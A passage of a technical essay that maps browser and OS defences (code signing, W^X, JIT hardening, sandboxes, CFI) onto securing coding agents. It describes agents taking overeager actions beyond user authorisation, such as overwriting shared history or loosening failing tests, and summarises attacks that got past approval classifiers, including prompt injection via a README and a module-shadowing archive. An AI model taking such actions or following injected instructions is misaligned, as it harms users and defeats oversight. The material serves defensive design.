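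Two settings on each process, called securebits, determine when interpreters must do so. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* sets out the four combinations:

| Restrict script files | Deny direct commands | A script in a file | A command typed in or passed as an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs, though the interpreter should still check so that administrators can log the answer | Runs |
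| On | Off | Runs only if the kernel would allow it | Runs |
| Off | On | Runs | The interpreter refuses it |
| On | On | Runs only if the kernel would allow it | The interpreter refuses it |

A process needs no special privileges to set these bits, and every process it starts inherits them. A harness could therefore set and lock them before opening a shell for the model. But a harness commonly passes the model's command to the shell as an argument, which the second setting forbids, so the agent could not even run `cat README.md`.

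Restricting only script files is more practical, but its effect depends on what makes a file executable. On an ordinary Linux system, that is mostly a permission the file's owner controls. The agent owns the files it creates, so it can write `check.js`, mark it executable and run it. If the administrator instead requires a signature through IMA, the agent can't run its own test until somebody signs it. Applying PaX's rule to files led to the same choice. According to the kernel's documentation, restricting scripts makes sense only where trusted code alone is executable.

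The check is more useful outside the agent's sandbox. A build server could set the file restriction and accept only scripts that a reviewer had approved. This would help enforce the rule that nothing with more authority than the agent may run what the agent can write. But an interpreter that never makes the call will still run any script.

PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, still runs unapproved scripts, but with fewer powers. Microsoft explains that under an App Control policy, scripts that the policy trusts run in "FullLanguage" mode and all others run in "ConstrainedLanguage" mode. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works*, a script in the constrained mode can't, for example, convert a number into a custom data type or attach itself to another PowerShell session, where it might steal information or run arbitrary code.

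This mode suits a coding agent better than blocking unapproved scripts, because a script can run with limited powers as soon as the agent has written it and gain full powers once somebody vouches for it. Administrators found the restrictions awkward even for human-written code. Microsoft (2017) conceded that many existing management scripts would stop working and advised organisations to update the policy to include the authority that had signed them. The mode also covers only PowerShell, and a constrained script can still delete the user's files with ordinary commands.

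### The agent's own signature

Under a signature rule, the edited test in the repair job can run only if someone signs it within seconds, and only the agent is certain to be available to do that.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) shows how an agent could have a signing identity. Each agent receives a certificate that names its model and lists its skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what it can do. The issuer hashes the list, and the agent keeps its access only while

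*H*(current skills) = *H*(skills in the certificate).

Adding or altering a skill changes the hash and cuts off access. The hash leaves out the agent's memories and preferences because they change all the time.

A prompt injection also arrives as context, so it can take over an agent without altering any skill or invalidating the certificate. If the stranger's issue report leads the agent to write a harmful test, the agent's signature on that test will still be genuine. The signature shows which agent produced the file and in what configuration, which would help an investigator, but it doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following.

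Key security is also a problem. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) notes that once signing is in place, the remaining danger is that someone compromises the key holder, as in every signing system. If an agent signs its own output, an attacker can persuade it to sign harmful code without stealing the key. The agent's signature also lacks the deterrent that Apple gets from knowing each developer's legal identity.

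### The user's approval

The person who asked for the repair has better standing to vouch for it. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each file write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

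Most commands that an agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

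The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to support a product change. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

Users reject far more of what an agent proposes when they can easily read it. They turned down 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan in English is easier to assess than a shell command, but approving it does not determine what the code will do.

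Many users stop reviewing commands. In June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had a standing rule that approved an interpreter with any arguments, such as every command beginning with `python`. Users who set such a rule recreate the interpreter gap, because one approval covers every script the agent writes in that language. A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts, but someone still has to read the rest.

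### Approval by a classifier

In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, replaces the user in allowing or blocking the actions Claude Code proposes. New sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project cannot turn on auto mode for its users because Claude Code ignores that setting in the project's own files.

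Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first quickly passes or flags each action, and the second, which is slower, reasons about flagged actions. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They don't receive tool output, which might contain a stranger's instructions, or the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

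Anthropic reports that auto mode stops roughly 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user authorised. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the agent might then overwrite shared history. The fast stage alone missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

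Newer results are better, though they come from different tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, wrote attacks designed to defeat the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project it was protecting.

A classifier with rates like these guards better against occasional mistakes than persistent ones. If an agent made ten attempts and each had an independent 89% chance of being stopped, the classifier would stop all ten only 31% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that tries another route after each block may find a kind of action the classifier misjudges. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

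The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can examine a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the tool call that wrote it is in the record, but it has no such record for a compiled program or a package that came from elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a task in which the user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running `./tool`. Auto mode allowed the command, but the tool also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. Nothing in the command's wording indicated a problem, since it was exactly what the user had requested. The paper proposes judging an action by its observed effects instead.

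Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, on the grounds that version control makes them reviewable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* mentions this exemption in describing a test of 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions.

A classifier can't do much to protect a deceived user. In one exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The classifier decides what is authorised based on what the user said, and in this case the instruction came from the user.

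### Tests and review before merging

The last candidate for vouching for code is the process that decides whether a change enters the project's main version. A build server runs the tests on a clean copy, a scanner looks for known problems, and a person reads the changes. The server can then sign the result. This signature can support all three claims, because the commit records where the change came from, its hash identifies the exact contents, and someone has examined them.

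*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that agents managing servers propose changes as pull requests, which people review before the changes take effect. This gives the team a record of changes and a way to reverse mistakes. A sample policy in the paper blocks an agent from deleting running software and directs it to open a pull request instead. No measurements support the framework yet.

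Merging happens at the end of a task, so this approval can't cover the dozens of times the agent ran the code while working on it, and those runs remain unsigned. The process can also be weaker than it looks if the agent can change the evidence, for example by loosening a failing test. Passing tests are useful evidence if the agent could not edit them, or if the reviewer reads the edited test as carefully as the repair. For the same reason, the build server should use the build instructions from the main version, not from the proposed change.

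Git can attach a signature to a commit. The signature covers the commit's files and history, because the commit's hash depends on both. But if an agent commits through the user's account with automatic signing turned on, each commit receives the user's signature, even if the user has read none of it. A reader would take the signature as evidence that the user approved the commit. If the agent has its own signing identity and the user signs only to approve code, readers can tell which commits the user approved.

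### Binding an approval to exact contents

If code changes after any of these parties approves it, the changed version can run without anyone noticing. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had this flaw in March 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) reports that a caller could get approval for a command such as `sh ./script.sh` and then rewrite the script. The command still matched the approval, so OpenClaw ran the new contents.

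Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had similarly trusted a project's tool settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) explains that once a user had accepted an entry in the settings file, anyone able to change the file could substitute a different command without triggering another prompt. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Cursor fixed this by asking for approval again whenever an entry changes.

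A command identifies a script only by its file name, so the harness uses a hash to detect whether the script's contents have changed since approval. At approval, the harness hashes the script and stores the result with the exact command, the folder and the program that will run it. Just before execution, it hashes the script again and refuses to continue if the two values differ. It must then run the same copy that it checked, because if it looked the file up again by name, somebody could replace the file between the check and the run. The Linux documentation likewise advises interpreters to check a file they have already opened rather than a path.

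According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw now tries to tie each approval to one local script and refuses to run that script if it has changed. The developers call this a best-effort measure because they can't model how every interpreter loads code. OSV's *CVE-2026-32978* (2026) records one result of this difficulty. An earlier version failed to recognise certain programs that run scripts, so it left those scripts unprotected.

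Hashing a single file is also not enough for the repair job, because an approval of `npm test` has to cover every file the command loads. Hashing a snapshot of the whole workspace would cover them all if the snapshot includes the installed packages and the code downloads nothing more when it runs.

Strict binding produces more requests for approval, because every edit cancels the previous approval. A human approver would soon be approving them without careful review. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Strict binding is therefore most practical with an automated approver during the work and a person approving the merge.

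### Packages, base images and builds

Signing works well for code that an agent uses but doesn't need to write. The date package, for example, existed before the repair began, so its publisher and users had time to examine it.

Publishers used to sign code with a private key that they kept for years, which made the key worth stealing, as Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for such a key. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes how it works. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as an employer's single sign-on, and receives a short-lived certificate. The signature goes into a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Anyone who installs the package can check that the certificate names the expected publisher, that the signature matches the contents and that the signature is in the log. Publishers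 can also search the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

In SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, a build service issues a signed statement, called provenance, that links a finished package to its source code and to the service that built it. At SLSA's third build level, the service must keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so an agent that edits a build script can't forge the statement. The agent can still insert harmful code, and the service will build it and issue accurate provenance for it.

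The same reasoning applies to a base image, the packaged set of files from which a sandbox starts. Podala Narasimha's example sandbox identifies its image by hash, so a changed image can't be substituted under the same name. For the repair job, a team could pin the image and the version of every existing package in advance, and would then have to decide only about the new date package.

### Signing agent skills

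A skill typically contains a file of instructions called `SKILL.md`, along with scripts and reference material. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) counted 64,000 skills in one public registry and 288,000 in another that May. According to the paper, the text of `SKILL.md` influences which skill an agent chooses and what the agent then does. A signature that covered only the scripts would leave these instructions open to tampering.

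In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a signing system for skill registries as future work. NVIDIA has since begun signing the skills it publishes, in what it calls a public experiment. Each signature covers the skill's whole folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check that fails if anyone has added a file, and cautions that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". However, the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement include an option that ignores unsigned files, so the check would still pass if someone added a file to a signed folder. The added file would matter if one of the skill's scripts loaded it or the agent read it.

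NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* requires a security scan, a trial in which agents attempt tasks with and without the skill, and a written description of the skill's owner and risks before the publisher signs it. The publisher then signs the exact folder that passed. These checks support the claim that the skill is safe, and the signature ties them to the files that users download.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work with one another, would have the software around the agent verify the distributor's signature on a skill before installing it. This would stop a substituted package, but a malicious distributor could still sign a harmful skill. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, signing is still useful in that case if a skill can use only the capabilities in its signed manifest, because a dishonest author then has to sign a list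 of the capabilities the attack needs, which investigators can use afterwards.

### Tools that change after approval

Many agents also use tools that run on somebody else's computer. Agents usually connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The user approves a tool based on this definition, but the provider can later change the description that the model reads or the code that runs the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, calls this a "rug pull" and states that current MCP clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

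*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool definition and give it a version number. The client stores a hash of the definition the user approved. It asks for approval again if the provider issues a new version or if the contents change under the same version number. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced related requirements for tool servers listed in Windows 11, including code signing and tool definitions that cannot change at run time.

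These measures protect a tool's definition better than its behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider quietly adds code that searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. Their scheme can include a hash of the tool's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. If the new code keeps the same interface, that hash stays the same, so nothing prompts the client to ask for approval again.

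Anthropic distinguishes between local and remote tools. Users can read a local tool's code, pin its version and check its hash before each run. They never have the code of a remote tool, and even with a signed statement from the provider, they would still have to trust the provider to run what it had signed. Anthropic continues to review the remote tools in its directory after listing them. It advises treating any others as untrusted and trying them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage.

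## Protecting compilers that produce code at run time

W^X and code signing both rule out a just-in-time (JIT) compiler. The compiler writes machine code into memory and the processor runs it moments later, so the memory must change from writable to executable, which PaX forbids. Nobody can sign that code in advance because it depends on what a script does during a particular visit to a page. A browser maker can sign the compiler, but the signature doesn't cover the code the compiler generates. Browsers therefore exempt their JIT compilers from one or both rules and protect them in other ways.

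These protections are worth testing on coding agents because a language model, like a compiler that produces code at run time, turns text from strangers into code that runs almost at once.

### Why attackers target JIT compilers

Any web page can include a script, so attackers can choose what a browser's JIT compiler compiles. The output runs as machine code with all the rights of the process that displays the page. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), which presents a small JavaScript engine with a machine-checked safety proof, explains that a mistake in the compiler's logic corrupts memory as well as producing a wrong answer, and that a typical browser attack begins with this kind of corruption.

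Many of these mistakes come from speculation. A JavaScript variable can hold a number, some text or an object, and the script doesn't declare which. The engine first interprets a function and records the types it encounters. Once the function has run often enough, the compiler produces machine code for those types only. For example, if an addition has only received small whole numbers, the compiler emits a fast whole-number addition. It puts a guard in front, a short check that the values still have the expected type. If the guard fails, the engine "deoptimises", meaning it abandons the fast code and continues in the interpreter.

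Guards take time, so the compiler removes those that its analysis finds unnecessary. If the analysis is wrong, the fast code may treat a number supplied by an attacker as the address of an object.

*The V8 Sandbox* (2024) gives a simplified example of such an error in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and Node.js. A loop reads each element of an array, converts it to a number and writes a result back to the same position. Because the loop has just read from that position, a second bounds check before the write looks redundant. But JavaScript lets scripts supply their own conversion functions, and a hostile script can supply one that shortens the array during the loop. If the compiler omits that check, the write then lands past the array's end. Writing the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust wouldn't prevent this, because the faulty write happens in the code the compiler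 generates.

Ebner takes the main figures on attacks from two sources. According to one, the V8 developers' article, every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that displays a page, and 60% of these exploits used a flaw in V8. Historically, roughly half of the V8 bugs that attackers exploited were in one of its compilers. If the same was true from 2021 to 2023, compiler bugs accounted for about 30% of the exploits.

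The other source, *Super Duper Secure Mode* (Norman, 2021), is a post about an experiment in Microsoft's Edge browser. It reports that about 45% of the V8 flaws given a public identifier since 2019 involved the JIT compiler. This is well above 30%, but the two estimates cover different periods and samples. The post also cites a Mozilla analysis in which more than half of the Chrome exploits found in real use abused a JIT bug.

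Later evidence also shows compilers accounting for around half of exploited V8 bugs. Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Mohabi* that 5 of the 12 exploits against V8 in 2025 would still have worked with the JIT compiler turned off. A defence that protects only the compiler therefore leaves attackers many other bugs to use.

### Write access for one thread at a time

Many JIT compilers used to keep the code they generated in memory that was always both writable and executable, so an attacker who exploited a memory bug could overwrite it. The obvious remedy is to switch each page between being writable and being executable, so that it is never both at once. *W^X JIT-code enabled in Firefox*, by de Mooij, describes how Firefox adopted this approach. Code pages are normally executable and not writable. When the engine needs to change some code, it makes the page writable and not executable,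 edits the code, and switches the page back.

Switching a memory page between writable and executable leaves a gap when a process has several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. A page's permission bits apply to all the threads in a process, so while one thread has a page open for writing, every other thread can write to it too. *Exploiting and Protecting Dynamic Code Generation* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a working attack on browsers that let web pages run scripts in background threads. The hostile web page makes a background thread start compiling. The main thread then uses a memory bug to overwrite the new code before the memory page becomes executable again.

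Memory protection keys can give write access to the compiling thread alone. On Intel processors that support them, each page has a four-bit key number, so pages can be divided into 16 groups. Each thread has its own register that sets which groups it may read or write. *libmpk* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which describes a software library for managing these keys, reports that updating the register took about 20 processor cycles, while changing page permissions through the kernel took more than 1,000.

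Park and colleagues used the keys in three JavaScript engines so that only the compiling thread could write to the code pages. Performance was within 1% of the unprotected versions. According to Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox*, V8 now uses such keys for its JIT compilers. Sharma and colleagues report that browsers have begun to drop page switching because it is slow, and to use hardware features such as these keys where available.

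The keys do not stop an attacker who can already run arbitrary code, because that attacker can ask the kernel to change the permissions. Another weakness, according to *Control-flow Integrity in V8*, is that the compiler assembles its output in ordinary memory before copying it to the protected pages. If an attacker alters the code before it is copied, the compiler's own thread will install the altered version. Protecting this temporary code is not enough, because the attacker can then change the record of where it is stored.

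The developers therefore propose treating the draft as untrusted and checking it just before the copy. The check would reject code that makes system calls, jumps to arbitrary places or changes the thread's key permissions. In preliminary tests, the check did not slow V8 on two standard benchmarks.

### Compiling in a separate process

Song and colleagues moved the compiler into a separate process so that no thread in the browser's process has write access to the generated code, even briefly. The two processes share the memory that holds the code, and the browser's process can execute it, but only the compiler's process can write to it. The change slowed V8 by 5.65% on a 64-bit system and 6.90% on a 32-bit one.

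*Mitigating arbitrary native code execution in Microsoft Edge* (Microsoft, 2017) describes a similar design that shipped in Edge. Under Arbitrary Code Guard, the Windows kernel prevents the process that displays a web page from making its code memory pages writable or creating new, unsigned ones. A JIT compiler can't work inside such a process, so Microsoft put Edge's compiler in a separate process with its own sandbox. The compiler process compiles the script and writes the result into the memory of the process that displays the web page. Edge also blocks the web page's process from starting other processes, which might run under weaker rules.

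This design requires a trustworthy compiler, and Song and colleagues assume that it has no security flaws. But Fratric (2018), of Google's security research team Project Zero, examined Edge's compiler process and found several flaws, which Microsoft fixed. Fratric expects similar problems in other browsers that separate the compiler. The page's process still has to send work to the compiler, so an attacker who controls that process can send malicious requests.

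Microsoft acknowledges that Arbitrary Code Guard also does not prevent return-oriented programming. Edge later switched to V8 and lost the protection for a time. V8's JIT compiler needed memory that was both writable and executable in the page's own process, so Edge could turn on Arbitrary Code Guard there only by turning the compiler off.

### JIT spraying and constant blinding

Page switching, memory keys and separate processes stop attackers from writing into code memory. In JIT spraying, the attacker instead gets the compiler to write harmful instructions there. *JIT spraying and mitigations* (Bania, 2010) describes how attackers used the technique against Flash, which compiled a language called ActionScript.

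The attacker's script contains a long calculation with many constants, which the compiler copies into the machine code it produces. The attacker chooses constants that are harmless numbers when the processor reads the code from its proper start, but become attack instructions when it starts one byte later. They work like the accidental fragments used in return-oriented programming. The script makes the compiler produce many copies of this code, so that the attacker can predict where one will be. The attacker then uses a separate memory bug to make the processor start at the wrong byte. W^X doesn't help, because a legitimate compiler put all these bytes on an executable page.

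Every such attack that Bania knew of used exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Flash's compiler turned each XOR into a five-byte instruction, and the attacker's constant filled four of the five bytes. For addition, multiplication and division, the compiler added conversions between number formats that broke up the pattern.

Constant blinding removes the attacker's control over these bytes. The compiler picks a random key *r* for each constant *c* and stores *c* XOR *r* in its place. It also emits an instruction that applies *r* again when the program runs. The original value returns, because

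(*c* XOR *r*) XOR *r* = *c*.

With a one-byte constant, the calculation might look like this:

| Step | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| The script's constant | 3C | 0011 1100 |
| The compiler's random key | A7 | 1010 0111 |
| The XOR of the two, stored in the code | 9B | 1001 1011 |
| 9B XOR A7, computed as the program runs | 3C | 0011 1100 |

The code page contains 9B and A7 but not 3C. If every key is equally likely, every stored value is too, whatever constant the attacker chose. For a four-byte constant, the chance of one particular stored value is 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. 3C still appears in a register while the program runs, but the processor uses it there as a number and doesn't execute it.

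Bania instead built a detector that scanned new code for long sequences of instructions with large constants before the code could run. It raised no false alarms on typical Flash-heavy sites. But attackers could split their code into short pieces joined by jumps, so Bania also had to scan for chains of jumps. Blinding doesn't need to recognise an attack, because it applies to every constant it covers.

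Constant blinding also complements running the compiler in a separate process. A compiler in its own process can still turn an attacker's script into machine code that contains bytes the attacker chose. A developer argues in Mozilla's bug tracker that Arbitrary Code Guard would not be effective in Firefox without constant blinding.

### Containing a compiler that has failed

*The V8 Sandbox* (2026), a conference talk, describes how V8's developers shifted their goal from making the compiler correct to containing the damage from compiler errors. The design assumes that an attacker can already read and write anything in V8's heap, the memory where the engine keeps a script's objects. It is meant to stop the attacker from corrupting memory elsewhere in the process.

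An attacker typically looks for an object on the heap that contains a memory address, such as the location of a large block of data, and changes the address to make the engine read or write anywhere in the process. V8 now reserves one terabyte of address space for the sandbox and replaces these addresses with 40-bit offsets from the sandbox's start. Since 2⁴⁰ bytes is one terabyte, any offset the attacker writes still points inside the sandbox. For data that has to remain outside, the heap holds only the number of an entry in a protected table, which contains the real address.

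These changes slow typical workloads by about 1% or less. An attacker now needs a V8 bug and a second bug that gets out of the sandbox. Sharma and colleagues count more than 150 sandbox bugs so far. Some arose because the sandbox was rolled out gradually, while parts of the design were still missing. Others arose because the compiler and the rest of the engine's own code are outside the sandbox and must treat everything they read from the heap as untrusted. In one case, that code read a function's parameter count from the heap, where an attacker could change it.

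Sharma and colleagues built a version of Firefox that puts the entire JavaScript engine, including its compilers, inside a sandbox. It was about 24% slower on a test of the whole browser and 25% slower on a test of JavaScript alone. They argue that the sandbox's boundary is easier to defend because other programs already generate much of the code that crosses it, but their prototype doesn't yet check everything that crosses.

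### Browsing without a JIT compiler

Browsers can also turn off the compiler and interpret every script. Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for people at high risk of attack, turns off Safari's JIT compiler except on sites the user exempts. Microsoft's *Enhance your security on the web with Microsoft Edge* describes two Edge modes that turn off the JIT compiler and turn on Arbitrary Code Guard. The stricter mode covers all sites except those the user exempts, and the balanced mode covers unfamiliar sites.

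The slowdown depends on the kind of work. Sharma and colleagues report that JIT compilers make JavaScript 3.5 to 7 times faster in Firefox's engine. V8's developers estimate that removing the compilers and rewriting the rest of the engine in a memory-safe language would slow heavy computation by a factor of 1.5 to 10 or more. Norman's team saw JavaScript benchmark scores fall by as much as 58% in Edge. If scores are proportional to speed, the same work took about 2.4 times as long. None of these figures comes from Safari, so the slowdown in its Lockdown Mode may differ.

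Turning the compiler off slowed ordinary browsing much less. Most of the hundreds of tests in Edge's performance lab showed no change. Page loading slowed the most, by about 17% on average in the tests that got slower. Start-up times stayed the same or improved.

Edge's experimental mode initially lacked WebAssembly, a compact code format that some sites need. According to PortSwigger's *Latest protections unveiled*, about 42% of people who had turned the mode off chose "other" as their reason and described problems related to WebAssembly, 29% named site compatibility, and only 15% said that pages loaded slowly.

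Turning off the compiler removes only roughly half of V8's bugs. Sharma and colleagues cite a study that found 23 flaws allowing remote code execution in the interpreter used by Edge's enhanced security mode.

### A language model as a code generator

The stranger's issue report in the repair job corresponds to a script on a hostile web page, but it can legitimately lead to a wider range of actions. A JIT compiler receives a complete program in a language with fixed rules. JavaScript on a web page has no command for reading arbitrary files, so if the compiled code reads them, the engine has a bug. A coding agent receives a request in English and may read files, start processes and install software to fulfil it, so reading arbitrary files need not involve a bug.

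Limiting write access to a single thread has a rough counterpart in the agent's workspace. The agent must edit source files, but the tests and packages it runs usually only need to read them. A harness could run those tests and packages under a separate identity that can read the source but not change it. The date package then could not rewrite the repaired function after the tests passed. Build tools would need a separate output folder, and the agent could no longer edit source files with commands that run under the restricted identity.

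This separation has the same weakness as memory keys. An attacker who can alter the compiler's draft doesn't need write access to the code pages. Similarly, a stranger without write access to the workspace can submit an issue report that misleads the model into writing harmful code there.

### Keeping the agent outside the place where its code runs

Edge's separate compiler process resembles an agent design that runs generated code apart from the model and harness. Edge's separation prevents the process that runs the generated code from tampering with that code, whereas the agent design prevents the generated code from tampering with the harness. If the harness and the generated code share an environment, a script that the agent runs may be able to change the harness's settings or read its credentials.

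Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. The first version ran everything inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files, so the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic judges that the change has minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that the generated code can reach.

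Willison (2026) calls this arrangement the external sandbox pattern and in November released three sandbox servers that demonstrate it. All three offer the same interface on the user's computer, and users can configure Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi to run its code through that interface. The pattern protects the user only if the agent uses the sandbox. If the harness keeps its ordinary shell tool, the model can use that tool to run commands outside the sandbox.

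The main objection to an outside harness is that it may have the power to grant exceptions, and attackers will try to exploit that power. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox's restrictions. According to Anthropic, a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without those restrictions. In the original Cowork, nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception.

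This objection is about the harness's authority more than its location. A harness that can only send commands into a virtual machine cannot grant exceptions, even if an attacker completely controls the model. In practice, an outside harness often gains other powers. Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers, the tools installed on the user's machine, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. A misled model can now use these tools to act outside the virtual machine. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which tools to allow.

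An outside process that approves actions can also fail without anyone persuading it. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put the attack's success rate at 80%. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran ordinary Python code. The archive contained a file with the same name as a standard Python module, so Python ran the attacker's file instead. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. Rehberger concluded that unattended agents should run in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox.

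### Fixed tools instead of free code

Turning off the JIT compiler resembles giving an agent a short list of fixed tools instead of a shell. For the repair job, the tools might read a file, replace some text, install an approved version of a package and run the tests. The model could choose a tool and fill in its inputs, but it couldn't write new commands.

The list still lets the model run its own code, because the test tool runs whatever the model has written in the test file. To prevent this, the developers would have to remove that tool too. The agent could then suggest a repair but couldn't try it out. The user or a build server would have to run the tests and report any failure, which would end the quick cycle of writing, running and correcting code.

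Anthropic regards this kind of loss as serious, arguing that coding agents are of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network. Even its chat product, claude.ai, can run code, but in a temporary environment that can't see the user's files. Anthropic says this keeps the possible damage very small but also limits what Claude can do. It doesn't say how large the loss is, so the effect of restricting agents to fixed tools is much less certain than the effect of browsing without a JIT compiler.

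With the compiler off, a browser still runs the same JavaScript and should get the same results, only more slowly, whereas an agent with fixed tools can't do some tasks at all. In this respect, such an agent is more like Edge's experimental mode without WebAssembly, which users abandoned mainly because it lacked features.

A fixed set of tools also fails if one of them accepts free text that another program will interpret. Snowflake's Cortex agent didn't ask the user before running commands that began with `cat`, which normally just displays a file. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a project's README that led the agent to run a `cat` command containing a second command that downloaded and ran a program. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. Willison doesn't trust lists of permitted commands and prefers to assume that an agent's command can do anything its process is allowed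 to do.

A restricted language is a compromise between fixed tools and a shell. One example is Monty, a limited form of Python with settings for maximum running time and memory. An agent could use Monty to reorganise a table of data or check a calculation, but not for the repair job, which needs Node.js, npm and the project's own packages.

### Defences that depend on a source program

Constant blinding has no equivalent for a model. The compiler can replace 3C with 9B and A7 because it can add an operation that restores the original value. This removes the bytes the attacker needs without changing what the script does. But an instruction hidden in an issue report works through its meaning, so a filter that reworded the report and kept its useful advice could keep the harmful advice too.

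Agent harnesses also have no counterpart to deoptimisation, which lets a browser fall back on an interpreter when a guard fails and run the same program without the speculation. A harness that blocks a command has no slower, safer way to do the same work, so the agent must try something else, ask the user or stop.

Both defences depend on the source program, which determines what the compiled code is supposed to do. It also makes testing easier, because engine developers can run one script through the compiler and the interpreter and look for differences. Ebner describes this as a standard way to find JIT bugs. A request such as "Fix the date problem" doesn't fully determine what an agent's code should do, because many different changes would satisfy it. The user also hasn't listed most of the things they would object to, such as reading credentials or weakening a test. A team can write a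 more detailed specification and tests that the agent can't edit, but these cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to describe.

The V8 sandbox's approach does apply to agents, because its protection doesn't depend on what the script was supposed to do. Developers can design an agent's sandbox on the same assumption, that the attacker already controls everything inside it. V8's developers test their sandbox on this assumption too. A special build of V8 lets testers read and change any memory inside the sandbox, and a testing mode detects when they corrupt memory outside it. A team can test an agent's sandbox the same way, by giving a tester a shell inside it and checking whether the tester can read or change anything outside. The test doesn't involve the model, so the result doesn't depend on whether a particular prompt misled it.

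## Keeping execution on permitted paths

Neither W^X nor code signing stops attacks that reuse code already in memory. Control-flow integrity (CFI) makes them harder by restricting the jumps a program may make between its own instructions. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) defined it as the rule that execution must follow a path through a graph fixed ahead of time.

The rule that execution must stay on permitted paths could apply to a coding agent at two levels. Compilers and processors can enforce it inside the native programs the agent depends on, such as its interpreter. A harness could also restrict the agent's own actions to a graph of permitted steps, fixed before the model reads any untrusted text.

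### A graph with five nodes

In a control-flow graph, each node is a piece of code and each edge is a jump the program may make. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of edge. A forward edge leads to a new place in the program, for example when one function calls another, and a backward edge returns to where the call came from.

Most jumps have a destination written into the instruction. An attacker can't change those destinations as long as the code is read-only, so a tool can check them once before the program starts. Computed jumps are dangerous because the program looks up their destinations while it runs. Returns work this way, and so do calls through a function pointer, which is the stored address of the function to call.

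CFI protects computed jumps with numeric labels. A tool puts a label at every legitimate destination and a check before every computed jump. If the destination doesn't carry the expected label, the program stops.

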